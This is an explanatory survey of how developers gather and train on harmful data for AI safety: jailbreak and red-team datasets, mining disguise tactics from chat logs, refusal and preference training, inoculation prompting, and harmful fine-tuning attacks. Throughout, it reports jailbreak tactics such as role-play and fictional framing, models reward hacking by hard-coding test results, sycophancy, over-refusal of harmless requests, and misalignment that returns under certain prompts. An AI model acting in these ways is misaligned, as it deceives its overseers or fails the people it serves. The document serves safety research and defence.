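Most of the flagged messages in public chat logs are sexual, so developers who want a model to refuse requests about fraud, weapons or stalking need other sources too. They pay people to attack their models, collect jailbreaks from the internet, and have models write harmful requests.

### Paid attackers

Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to try to elicit harmful replies from its models, and published 38,961 of their attacks (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). Each attack is a conversation on a topic the worker chose. At every turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, so Anthropic collected preference data as well as harmful requests.

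The open instructions produced a wide range of attacks, from requests for slurs to subtle attempts to obtain misinformation, but about 50 people wrote roughly 80% of them. Anthropic paid most workers per set of five conversations, and some saved time by repeatedly filling in a template for insults. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had learned some Python. Anthropic's staff also found that role-play could get around the safety training, but the published attacks don't include that method.

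The workers' judgements are unreliable on technical subjects, because someone who knows no chemistry can't tell dangerous instructions from nonsense. Even on ordinary subjects, people disagreed about what counted as a successful attack. Three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the conversations on the five-point scale the attackers had used. Agreement was only 0.32 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

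### Online communities and games

Many people write and share jailbreaks without being paid. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord servers and websites that collect prompts. The prompts dated from December 2022 to December 2023, and 1,405 of them were jailbreaks. To identify the jailbreaks, the researchers relied largely on users' own tags on their posts. Three people then labelled a sample of 400 prompts, with almost perfect agreement (kappa 0.93).

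The jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected online are closer to what a public chatbot faces than those crowdworkers write on request. Of the 803 accounts that shared them, 79% did so only once, while 28 kept improving theirs for more than 100 days. Such a collection goes out of date quickly, though. Until August 2023 most of the jailbreaks came from Discord and Reddit, but from September more than three quarters came from websites. A shared jailbreak is also often a wrapper that users can put around any request. It shows how people attack a model but not what they want from it, so Shen and colleagues needed a separate set of forbidden questions to test the jailbreaks.

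Public contests and games have a similar limitation. HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest, collected more than 600,000 prompts from people trying to make a model output a set phrase. In Tensor Trust, an online game, players try to get past the instructions that guard each other's accounts. Such contests and games attract many inventive attackers cheaply, but the outputs they try to produce are harmless, so a developer still has to find harmful requests elsewhere.

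### Safe and unsafe answers

Some datasets focus on the answers instead. BeaverTails, from Peking University, labels pairs of questions and answers as safe or unsafe. One release has 30,207 pairs in 14 categories of harm, according to *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026). The related PKU-SafeRLHF labels the safer of two answers to each request. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) started from 43,452 of its pairs in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*.

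Developers can use labelled answers to train a safety classifier or teach a model to prefer one answer to another. But the labels reflect the people who made them. *BeaverTails* (2023) acknowledges that its 70 crowdworkers had similar cultural backgrounds, which may have narrowed the range of preferences in the data. The requests also tend to be plain questions with little disguise.

### Mining tactics from logs

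WildTeaming is a method for finding the ways real users disguise harmful requests. Researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions applied it to LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024).

They began with every single-exchange conversation in which OpenAI's moderation service had flagged the request or the reply. Many of the requests were harmful but undisguised. To remove these, the team sent every request to Tulu 2, an open model with light safety training, and had Llama Guard judge the answers. They kept a request only if the answer was harmful, assuming that some tactic had got it past the model's training. About 16,850 requests remained.

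The researchers then read about 200 of these requests and defined 35 tactics by hand. They gave GPT-4 those definitions and had it analyse every request. GPT-4 first restated the harmful request in plain terms. It then listed the tactics used, both known and new, with a definition of each and the passage where it appeared. This produced 105,438 tactics, or about six per request. Common ones included role-play, fictional settings and coded language.

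Most of these were repeats, often under different names. The team therefore computed embeddings of the definitions instead of the names and grouped them into 5,688 clusters, using a similarity threshold of 0.75. A stricter threshold would have split some clusters into several "new" tactics.

The two logs overlap surprisingly little. WildChat alone gave 3,903 clusters and LMSYS-Chat-1M gave 2,526, which add up to 6,429. If the clustering was consistent, only about 740 clusters occurred in both logs, so a third log would probably add many new ones. Some of the difference between the logs may come from GPT-4 describing the same tactic in different ways.

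The method misses harmful conversations that the moderation service didn't flag, attacks spread over several messages, and attacks that failed against Tulu 2.

### How varied were the older datasets?

The team also searched for tactics in existing collections, including public datasets for safety training:

| Source | Requests examined | Distinct tactics | Tactics per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 8,981 | 3,903 | 6.9 |
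| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 7,873 | 2,526 | 5.5 |
| Jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues | 666 | 510 | 6.6 |
| Safe-RLHF | 500 | 84 | 2.1 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 500 | 66 | 1.8 |
| Safety-Tuned Llamas | 500 | 66 | 1.8 |

The gap between 66 and 3,903 exaggerates the difference, because a larger sample nearly always contains more distinct tactics. The jailbreaks from online communities are a fairer comparison because they included only a third more requests than the safety datasets, yet they contained six to eight times as many tactics.

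The number of tactics per request doesn't depend on sample size in the same way, but it has another bias, because the researchers selected log requests that had gotten past a model and took ordinary samples from the safety datasets. Still, the comparison supports their main point that public safety data consisted mostly of plain requests and gave models little practice with disguised ones.

### Building WildJailbreak

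The team used the tactics to build WildJailbreak, a training set of about 262,000 requests with answers. It has four groups:

| Group | Pairs | Request | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | GPT-4 writes a direct harmful request | GPT-3.5 refuses and suggests an alternative |
| Plain benign | 50,050 | GPT-4 writes a harmless request that sounds harmful or concerns a sensitive topic | GPT-3.5 helps |
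| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | GPT-4 or Mixtral disguises a plain harmful request | The refusal from the plain version |
| Adversarial benign | 78,706 | GPT-4 or Mixtral gives a plain benign request the same kind of disguise | GPT-3.5 helps |

For example, a plain harmful request might ask for a message that tricks an aunt out of her savings. A plain benign one might ask how to protect her from such a message. The adversarial versions might put each request inside a long fictional story. If only the harmful request came with a story, the model could learn to refuse stories instead of fraud. The benign groups are meant to prevent this kind of over-refusal.

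GPT-4 wrote the plain harmful requests for 13 categories of risk, using five hand-picked examples for each. Software then removed near-copies, and a classifier removed requests that were not harmful. To write the disguised versions, the models applied two to seven tactics at a time, drawn from the 500 most common clusters of tactics. The dataset therefore leaves out more than 90% of the clusters the team found, but it includes those a chatbot is most likely to encounter.

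### The off-topic and low-risk filters

A model that disguises a request can easily change its meaning. It might turn the request about the aunt into a warning against fraud, or into a story in which nobody loses money. If the dataset still paired the result with a refusal, a model trained on it would learn to refuse a harmless request.

The off-topic filter uses a model that compares two texts and estimates whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or is neutral. It keeps a disguised request if the combined probability of "supports" and "neutral" is at least 0.9. This catches a reversal of meaning, but it may be weaker against a request that has changed topic, because unrelated texts usually count as neutral.

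The low-risk filter is a classifier that removes disguised requests that are no longer harmful. The team trained it on 8,786 harmful and 7,486 benign requests, using only those that GPT-4 labeled the same way under four differently worded prompts. They built their own classifier because Llama Guard made systematic errors on their data. For the adversarial benign group, they instead kept only the requests that the filter rated as low risk.

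Together, the filters cut the average number of attempts needed to get a harmful answer out of Vicuna-7B from 3.64 to 2.46 in a test on 41 harmful requests. But the low-risk classifier matched human labels on only 81% of adversarial requests, compared with 90% of plain ones, so some disguised requests in WildJailbreak probably have the wrong kind of answer. The worst error is a harmful request in the benign group, because training on it teaches the model to help.

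### Synthetic data built on synthetic data

In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with WildJailbreak and added new attacks by applying three automatic jailbreak methods to plain requests, both harmful and benign. The resulting dataset, ReSA, has 80,426 examples.

Their first filter tests each request by its answer, much as WildTeaming did with Tulu 2. A model without safety training answers each harmful request, and Llama Guard 3 checks the result. The filter drops an example if a request labeled harmful gets a safe answer or one labeled benign gets an unsafe answer. The dataset has only 12,412 plain harmful requests, compared with 50,050 in WildJailbreak. Llama Guard's mistakes may explain part of the difference, since the filter also drops an actually harmful request when Llama Guard misses an unsafe answer.

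Synthetic data lets a developer choose how many examples of each kind to include, even rare ones, but it also carries over patterns from the models that generate it. WildTeaming had to thin out disguised requests that began with the same few phrases, and it acknowledges that its attacks don't fully resemble those of real users.

### Misuse of agents

An agent is a model that acts through software tools, for example by sending emails or running code. Agents need their own negative examples because harm can come from a series of actions that each look ordinary. Exporting a customer list, drafting a letter from a bank and sending 5,000 emails are all routine office tasks, but together they could be fraud. *AgentHazard* (2026) presents 2,653 test cases of this kind, where the harm is often clear only from the whole sequence. A filter that reads one message at a time would miss many of these cases.

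Several collections from 2025 and 2026 contain data for training agents to refuse. AgentAlign has 4,956 harmful and 9,783 benign instructions, but *ToolSafe* (2026) reports that the harmful ones came only with refusals, so it used GPT-4o to generate the sequences of actions an agent might take in response. Refusals alone are enough to teach a model to decline at the start, but not to stop halfway through a task that turns out to be harmful.

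ToolSafety is larger, with 15,569 multi-turn conversations. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) kept 6,234 of them after requiring at least one use of a tool with a valid technical description. The rest may still be useful for training, since a conversation in which the agent correctly refuses may contain no tool use.

Developers also take training examples from safety benchmarks. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) used Agent-SafetyBench, which has about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments. Some tasks hide harmful instructions in a tool's output, so the user may not have asked for anything harmful. Developers need a different benchmark to test a model trained on these tasks.

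*AgentSafeEvo* (2026), the newest collection, describes synthetic attacks covering 50 types of work and about 7,000 tools. It is also among the most restricted, because it withholds the system that generates the attacks in order to limit misuse.

### Answers that refuse and then comply

Each harmful request collected for safety training also needs a suitable answer or a correct label. During preparations to train on WildJailbreak, WildTeaming examined the data behind Tulu 2 and found harmful requests whose answers first refused and then complied. In an invented example, an answer declines to write a fake reference letter, then adds a complete draft "for illustration". A filter that checks only the opening would count this as a refusal, and a model trained on it would learn to apologise and then comply with the harmful request.

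The team removed every answer that contained common refusal phrases, such as "I apologize, but", which left about 300,000 examples. This rule takes little computing power, but it deletes sound refusals along with contradictory ones and misses contradictory answers that use other phrases.

Removing the old refusals also made the model much less safe. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the original data gave harmful answers to 20.8% of a set of direct harmful requests, compared with 59.1% when trained without the refusals. Removing them, despite their faults, made sense only because the team had better ones to add. With 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak added, the rate fell to 3.1%.

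### Wrong and misunderstood labels

Errors in published safety labels are common. Zhu et al., in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, found and corrected errors in an average of 6.16% of labels across 11 datasets from well-known sources, including Anthropic's red-team data, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF.

According to *Protect* (2025), keyword-based labels are common in public safety datasets and prone to both false positives and false negatives because they ignore context, as word-list filters do. Its developers had a stronger model propose new labels, then checked samples by hand.

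A correct label can also mislead a developer who misunderstands it. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the "chosen" answer is only the safer of two, and both may be harmful. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge every answer separately, and it rated 82.2% of the chosen answers unsafe. In HH-RLHF, the "rejected" answer was often just less helpful, and the judge rated 87.2% of the rejected answers safe. By these rates, at most about 15% of the 92,840 pairs in the two datasets could have a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. These figures depend on a single judge and its policy, but the judge's errors are unlikely to explain such large proportions.

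*WILDTEAMING at Scale* reports training results that fit this explanation. Training on its data without refusals gave a harmful-answer rate of 59.1%. Adding the preferred answers from SafeRLHF as examples to imitate raised the rate to 77.4%, while adding preferred answers from HH-RLHF instead lowered it to 45.3%. Developers who use preference data for supervised fine-tuning therefore have to check that the preferred answers are safe in themselves, not merely safer than the alternatives.

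The reasoning that accompanies an answer can also contain contradictions. The examples in ReSA include a written safety analysis, and Cao and colleagues used a second filter to remove examples whose analysis called an answer unsafe but found no broken rule, or called it safe but listed violations.

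## How can a model learn from harmful examples without imitating them?

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, which normally makes the model more likely to produce the text it is trained to predict. If that text is a harmful answer, the model learns to give harmful answers, even if a column in the dataset marks the answer as unsafe, because that column is not part of the model's input. Developers who want to keep harmful examples therefore have to stop using the harmful text as the target, change the loss, or change the text around it.

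### Refusals as targets

The simplest method pairs a harmful request with a refusal and computes the loss on the refusal alone. For a request *x* and an answer made of the tokens *y₁*, *y₂* and so on, the loss is

*L = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − …*

The training loss has one term for each token of the refusal, and a term is large if the model gave that token a low probability. Loss masking leaves the request's tokens out of the loss, so the model reads the request but isn't trained to write one. Without masking, training on thousands of jailbreaks would also train the model to write them.

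Masking helps with conversation logs too. If a chatbot gave a harmful reply early in a conversation and a good one later, the developer can leave the harmful reply in as context and compute the loss only on the good one.

However, the loss doesn't show the model why a refusal is right. Suppose a user asks for a text message that would trick an aunt out of her savings. A model could lower its loss by learning to refuse to help with fraud, or by learning to refuse any request that mentions aunts or savings.

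### Why a model needs harmless look-alikes

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* tested this in 2024 with WildJailbreak, its dataset of harmful and benign requests, both plain and adversarial (disguised). The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 300,000 general examples without refusals, then repeated the training with different parts of WildJailbreak added. All figures are percentages.

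| Safety data added | Attack success, direct requests (HarmBench) | Attack success, adversarial requests | Refusals of benign adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
| All four groups | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Harmful groups only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 |
| Plain groups only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| Plain harmful only | 5.0 | 58.2 | 2.0 |
| Adversarial groups only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
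| Adversarial harmful only | 32.1 | 1.0 | 54.8 |

The model trained only on the harmful groups gave the fewest harmful answers to adversarial requests, but it also refused more than half of the harmless requests written in the same style. In its training data, every elaborate role-play or fictional frame came with a refusal, so refusing anything elaborate fit the data as well as recognising the harm did. Benign look-alikes with helpful answers raise the loss for a model that does this. If it puts a probability of 0.99 on refusing a harmless story, the helpful opening gets at most 0.01, and the loss on its first token is at least 4.6.

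Plain harmful requests caused much less over-refusal. The model whose safety data contained only these requests refused 10.4% of the harmless but alarming-sounding questions in XSTest, compared with 8.4% for the model without safety data. This is probably because the 300,000 general examples already contained many plain requests with helpful answers, but few harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks.

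Training on plain examples also gave little protection against disguised, or adversarial, requests. The model trained on both plain groups answered only 1.9% of direct harmful requests but 57.5% of adversarial ones. A developer who tested only direct requests would have rated this model the safest in the table.

The results for adversarial requests are probably too favourable, because the team made the test requests with the same method as the training data. On jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected from online communities, adding all four groups cut the success rate from 66.0% to 14.0%, a large improvement but still well above 1.7%. General ability changed little, with a small loss on one test of chat quality and a gain on another.

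Adding 2,000 safety examples made the model clearly safer, but the best results required up to 60,000 alongside 150,000 general examples. Olmo 3's smaller reasoning model used even more safety examples.

### Learning from a rejected answer

Refusal training discards the harmful answer, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses it as the rejected response in a preference pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO as a way to train on preferences without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model.

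*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains the derivation. Reinforcement learning from preferences looks for a model that earns a high reward *r* while staying close to a reference model *π_ref*, usually the model before preference training. The ideal solution gives each answer the probability

*π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)*

Here *β* sets how strongly to penalise moving away from the reference, and *Z(x)* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

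*r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)*

As with an ordinary reward model, only the difference between two answers' rewards matters. Both answers respond to the same request, so *Z(x)* cancels. With *y_w* as the preferred answer, *y_l* as the rejected one and *π* as the model in training, the loss is

*L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )*

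The first logarithm inside the brackets measures how much more likely the refusal has become since training began, and the second does the same for the harmful answer. The function *σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))* turns the difference into a probability that the refusal is preferred to the harmful answer. The outer −log makes the loss large when this probability is low.

Suppose *β* is 0.1. At the start the model is identical to the reference, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. After some training, the log-probability of the refusal has risen by 4 and that of the harmful answer has fallen by 10. The difference is 14, and multiplying it by *β* gives 1.4, so the loss is −log σ(1.4), or about 0.22.

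The loss would be the same if the refusal had fallen by 2 and the harmful answer by 16. DPO rewards a wider gap between the two, even if both answers become less likely. It also doesn't require the preferred answer to be good. A detailed scam message and a vague one still make a valid pair, because the model only has to learn which is worse.

This explains why preference data can work badly for supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the preferred answer itself. If that answer is the vague scam message, or one of the many unsafe preferred answers that Kumar and colleagues found, the model learns to write similar answers.

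*WILDTEAMING at Scale* also reports fine-tuning on a mixture of existing public safety data, including the preferred answers from two preference datasets. Attacks on HarmBench then succeeded 66.0% of the time, more often than with no safety data, and the team suggests that poor target answers like these were the reason. The mixture did cut the success rate of jailbreaks from online communities to 27.3%, perhaps because it contained examples from the same collection.

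### Unlikelihood training

Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of unwanted tokens directly, without a preferred answer for comparison. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) introduced it to stop models from repeating themselves. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) gives the loss at each position *t* as

*L_UL = −Σ log(1 − p(c | x_<t))*

where the sum runs over a set of unwanted tokens *c*, and *x_<t* is the text so far. If the model gives an unwanted token a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 2.30. At 0.1 it is only 0.11, so the pressure fades once the token becomes unlikely.

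The penalty gives no guidance on what to write instead. Developers therefore add it to the ordinary loss on good text, with a weight *α*, as *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (2023) describes:

*L = L_MLE + α L_UL*

Here *L_MLE* is the ordinary loss.

The method suits reducing repetition because software can identify exactly which tokens are repeats, but harmful content is harder to locate. Most tokens in a scam message are words like "the" and "your", and penalising every token in the message could damage the model's ordinary writing without removing the idea of the scam. A developer could penalise only the harmful passages, but would first have to find them.

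### Giving the same answer with and without a disguise

Many jailbreaks wrap a request that the model already refuses when asked plainly, so the model's own refusals can serve as training answers. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) gave each model a plain harmful request, saved its refusal, put the request inside a jailbreak, and fine-tuned the model to answer the jailbreak version with the saved refusal. They trained only on cases where the model had refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak version, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

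For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate on the ClearHarm test fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused many more harmless requests that looked harmful. Irpan and colleagues had left such requests out of the training data to compare methods in isolation, and they expect that adding some would reduce these refusals.

They also tried two alternatives. One trained the model to produce matching internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, for the plain and wrapped requests. Average attack success across two tests was 38.1% with this method, compared with 5.7% with saved refusals, but the model answered 88.3% of the harmless look-alikes, compared with 75.5%. The other was DPO, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the model's reply to the jailbreak as the rejected one. It often stopped at least as many jailbreaks but reduced helpfulness more.

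Fresh answers may also avoid the flaws of answers written by older models, which developers often reuse even though those models may be less capable or follow an outdated policy. In tests of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistakes, Irpan and colleagues found that old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo gave worse results than fresh ones on almost every model. For jailbreaks, the results were mixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more harmless look-alikes on one test after training on refusals from Gemini 2.0 Flash than after training on its own, but the older answers consistently lowered scores for general knowledge.

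Irpan and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash may not have been outdated enough for training on its answers to do much harm. WildJailbreak's refusals come from GPT-3.5, an older model, so a developer using the dataset today has good reason to keep the requests and generate new answers.

### Answering first, then checking

A disguised request can be hard to recognise as harmful, but the answer it asks for is often obviously harmful. Cao and colleagues' Answer-Then-Check method therefore has the model write a hidden summary of the answer it would give, then check the summary against a safety policy before replying to the user.

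For the training data, a second model summarised the harmful answers that had been used to filter the requests. The target text for each harmful request contains the harmful summary, an analysis of which rule it breaks, and a refusal. For 524 requests about self-harm, the final reply is supportive instead of a flat refusal.

Cao and colleagues report that the method beat 13 other defences while keeping over-refusal low, and that 500 examples worked about as well as all 80,000. That is far fewer than WildJailbreak needed, perhaps because each example explains the refusal. Adding 1,000 ordinary examples taught the model to skip the check for everyday requests, which saves time.

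The model does imitate harmful answers here, in a part of its output that the user isn't supposed to read. If a product displayed or stored that text, the summary could reveal what the model refused to tell the user. A version trained with reinforcement learning reduces this risk by also rewarding the model for a safe summary.

### A separate safety classifier

Developers can instead leave the harmful text out of the chat model's training and use it to train a safety classifier. For a text with label *y*, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and a predicted probability *s* that it is unsafe, the usual loss is

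*L = −y log s − (1 − y) log(1 − s)*

The harmful text is only an input, so the classifier learns to recognise it without learning to write it. For a scam message labelled unsafe, the training loss is 2.30 if the classifier gives a probability of 0.1 that the message is unsafe, and 0.11 if it gives 0.9. The classifier needs benign examples that resemble harmful ones, for the same reason the chat model does.

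A classifier can screen training data or block requests and replies in a live product, and developers can update it without retraining the chat model. But the chat model itself is no safer, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the classifier.

### Tagging harmful text

Tagging keeps harmful text in the chat model's training data but marks it with a special token, which the developer leaves out when the model is in use.

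Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, applied this to dangerous biology. They scored each sentence in a collection of biology papers for hazard, put the token before sentences that scored above a threshold, and continued pretraining on the result. They then fine-tuned the model on each hazardous question twice, once with the token and the hazardous answer, and once without the token and with a refusal. The loss excluded the token, so the model never learned to write it.

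They compared this with refusal training on the same data without the hazardous answers. These are the results for a 14-billion-parameter model, in percent. The first two columns come from multiple-choice tests and the last two from open-ended questions.

| Training | Correct on hazardous questions | Correct on general questions | Hazardous questions refused | Ordinary virology questions refused |
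|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 79.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Refusals only | 1.9 | 47.9 | 94.7 | 48.2 |
| Token and refusals | 17.9 | 74.2 | 87.9 | 30.1 |

Refusal training alone suppressed more of the hazardous answers, but the model became much less useful. With tagging, the model kept most of its general ability, though it still refused almost a third of ordinary virology questions. Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely if it has learned the answer it should withhold. In another experiment, they varied how many of the hazardous training answers were correct. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were more selective in what they refused, although the correlation was moderate (0.54 across 24 runs).

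Typing the token into a question didn't make the model give the hazardous answers. But this defence depends on the provider controlling how text enters the model. Tagging doesn't remove the hazardous knowledge, so it is a poor choice for a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

A flawed answer sometimes also teaches something useful. A code sample may be well documented but contain a security hole, and deleting the sample would lose the documentation. Inoculation prompting keeps the answer unchanged and adds a request for the flaw to the training prompt. The developer removes the request when training ends.

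Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, showed this by training a model on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. They added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example. When tested without the instruction, the model answered new questions in English, but still often in capitals.

The difference in loss may explain why. If the model normally gives a Spanish opening a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.95, the loss is only 0.05, so training puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish by default. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the model still has to learn those.

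Tan and colleagues then applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of flawed examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more broadly. An instruction describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour on three datasets, but models trained on insecure code still wrote it.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, used more specific instructions and did reduce the flaws themselves. In one experiment, they trained a model on coding answers that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its result. Asking for such code during training made the model write it less often afterwards and solve more problems correctly. The method also reduced harassment by a model trained on toxic Reddit replies.

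The instruction's wording can matter a great deal. In a test of sycophancy, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way. Wichers and colleagues recommend trying several instructions on the untrained model and choosing whichever most reliably produces the bad behaviour. Instructions that produced it more reliably also tended to protect the model better later, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 across four settings.

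Results vary more in reinforcement learning experiments on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated almost every time with the instruction present and almost never once it was removed. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that inoculated models learned to cheat but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never cheated. They also mention another team's replication that found no measurable benefit. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models still cheated on 23% to 45% of coding tasks, depending on the prompt, and lost most of the accuracy they should have gained from training.

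### Does any added instruction work?

One objection is that a model may tie everything it learns to the added text, whatever that text says. Removing the text would then weaken all the new behaviour, good and bad, and a test that measured only the bad behaviour would make the method look successful. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the effect to this conditioning.

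Some evidence supports the objection. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Inoculate Everything* that inoculating every example also weakened behaviour they wanted to keep. But conditioning can't explain the whole effect, because irrelevant instructions are much less effective. Wichers and colleagues tried several in their coding experiment, and all did much worse than instructions to cheat. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely resembled a working instruction but didn't mention errors in the code, and it failed to prevent emergent misalignment.

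Conditioning may also leave behind bad behaviour that a prompt similar to the training one can trigger. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it on insecure code. The model looked well behaved on standard questions but gave misaligned answers when a system prompt merely described it as truthful. In another experiment, an instruction that meant the opposite of the one used in training also brought back the unwanted behaviour.

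Training a model on its own answers reduced misaligned replies but didn't eliminate them. In an experiment that trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, repeating the training instruction afterward led to misaligned replies about 12% of the time when the model had written the answers itself, and 22% when another model had. A developer therefore has to test an inoculated model both with prompts that resemble the training instruction and without them.

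Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced the leakage by inoculating only some of the data. They set aside a clean subset of 5% of the examples, paired them with varied ordinary prompts, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training data. The models showed less of the bad behaviour under ordinary prompts and kept more of the good behaviour. Flawed examples in the clean subset increased leakage substantially, while clean examples that received the inoculation instruction did little harm. A filter should therefore label an example clean only when it is very likely to be clean, even if the filter misses many clean examples.

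Others have replaced the instruction with a token that users can't type. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that unsafe behaviour belongs in a special "quarantine" context. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice inside that context. Outside the quarantine context, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that was fine-tuned with the same prompts but hadn't been trained on the documents. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better than this method, and similar wording could reactivate the behaviour without the token.

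Africa and Holmes instead taught a frozen model the meaning of a new token from about a thousand pairs of good and bad answers. They used the token as the inoculation instruction and deleted it before deployment. One model trained on dangerous sports advice with an ordinary English instruction gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when a user typed that instruction. With the token method, the figure was 0.1%. However, the method failed for sycophancy and harassment. In two of the three models, an attacker with access to the weights could also search for a string that brought back much of the dangerous advice.

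The weaknesses of inoculation matter beyond small experiments. Africa and Holmes, citing Anthropic's risk reports, write that the company has used inoculation in high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

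## What can go wrong when harmful data is stored, published or gathered from strangers?

Many developers who keep harmful examples publish them so that others can build on the work. Developers also collect data from users and crowdworkers they have never met. A stranger can use published examples to undo a model's safety training, or plant new harmful examples in the next model's data. The material can also hurt the people who label it, and some of it is illegal to possess.

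### Published answers as attack data

Fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training as well as add it. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on attacks that train a finished model on harmful answers until it stops refusing. One of the first experiments it lists, from October 2023, needed only 100 examples.

BeaverTails is the most common source of harmful answers for testing defences. According to *Representation Noising* (2024), it has 333,963 question-answer pairs, and anyone can use their safety labels to pick out the unsafe ones. In the survey's tables, 16 of 38 defences use BeaverTails as their harmful data, and another four use HH-RLHF or Anthropic's red-team attacks. Only two of the 23 attack papers use BeaverTails. These counts cover academic research, so they don't show how often people use the dataset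 to build models for real misuse.

Extra safety training doesn't reliably prevent this kind of attack. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with downloadable weights against nine tampering methods. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model complied. Every model, including five given extra training to resist tampering, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack while losing no more than 10% of its score on a knowledge test.

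A company that fine-tunes models for its customers has more control, because it can screen what they upload. OpenAI and Google do this, according to Huang and colleagues, who found that one moderation model missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. At that rate, about 77 of 1,000 harmful examples would get through, so it is safer to reject a heavily flagged upload than to delete the flagged examples and train on the rest.

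The company can also add safety data. In *Data to Defense*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) use curated text before, during and after a customer's fine-tuning, and report safe responses in up to 100% of cases. The steps during and after fine-tuning only work if the company controls the training, so they can't protect a downloaded model.

### Should harmful datasets be public?

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* argues that the benefits of releasing WildJailbreak for safety research far outweigh the risk it adds beyond what attackers could already do. Attacks need few examples, which supports this argument. Someone who needs 100 harmful answers can write them or generate them with a weakly protected model, as the BeaverTails team did with Alpaca-7B. Withholding a large public dataset would barely slow that person down.

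The argument is weaker for expert knowledge, because few people could write 100 accurate answers about dangerous biology, while most could write 100 insults. WildJailbreak is also an easy case because it pairs harmful requests with refusals. Its disguised requests still work as attacks on some models, so *WILDTEAMING at Scale* describes a plan to give access only to researchers who accept the terms and give a valid reason for needing the data.

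Harmful answers have defensive uses too. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used unsafe answers from SafeRLHF to find training examples that weaken safety. Removing those examples cut the success rate of one automated attack by up to 22%. This method would not have worked with a dataset containing only requests.

Gated access is a compromise between open release and secrecy. Users have to log in, accept conditions and explain their planned use before they can download *GuidedBench*, a set of 200 harmful test requests. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which helped create WildJailbreak, says in its *Responsible use guidelines* that it may limit some tools for the public while giving researchers broader access. A gate discourages casual misuse and leaves a record of who asked for the data, but people can lie on the form, and the publisher loses control once someone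 reposts the data.

Publishing requests without answers removes the text an attacker would train on. Three of the eight safety datasets in the survey's overview contain only requests. But other details can also be sensitive. GuidedBench pairs each request with a description of what a successful harmful answer should contain, which helps evaluators but could also help an attacker.

### How many planted documents does it take?

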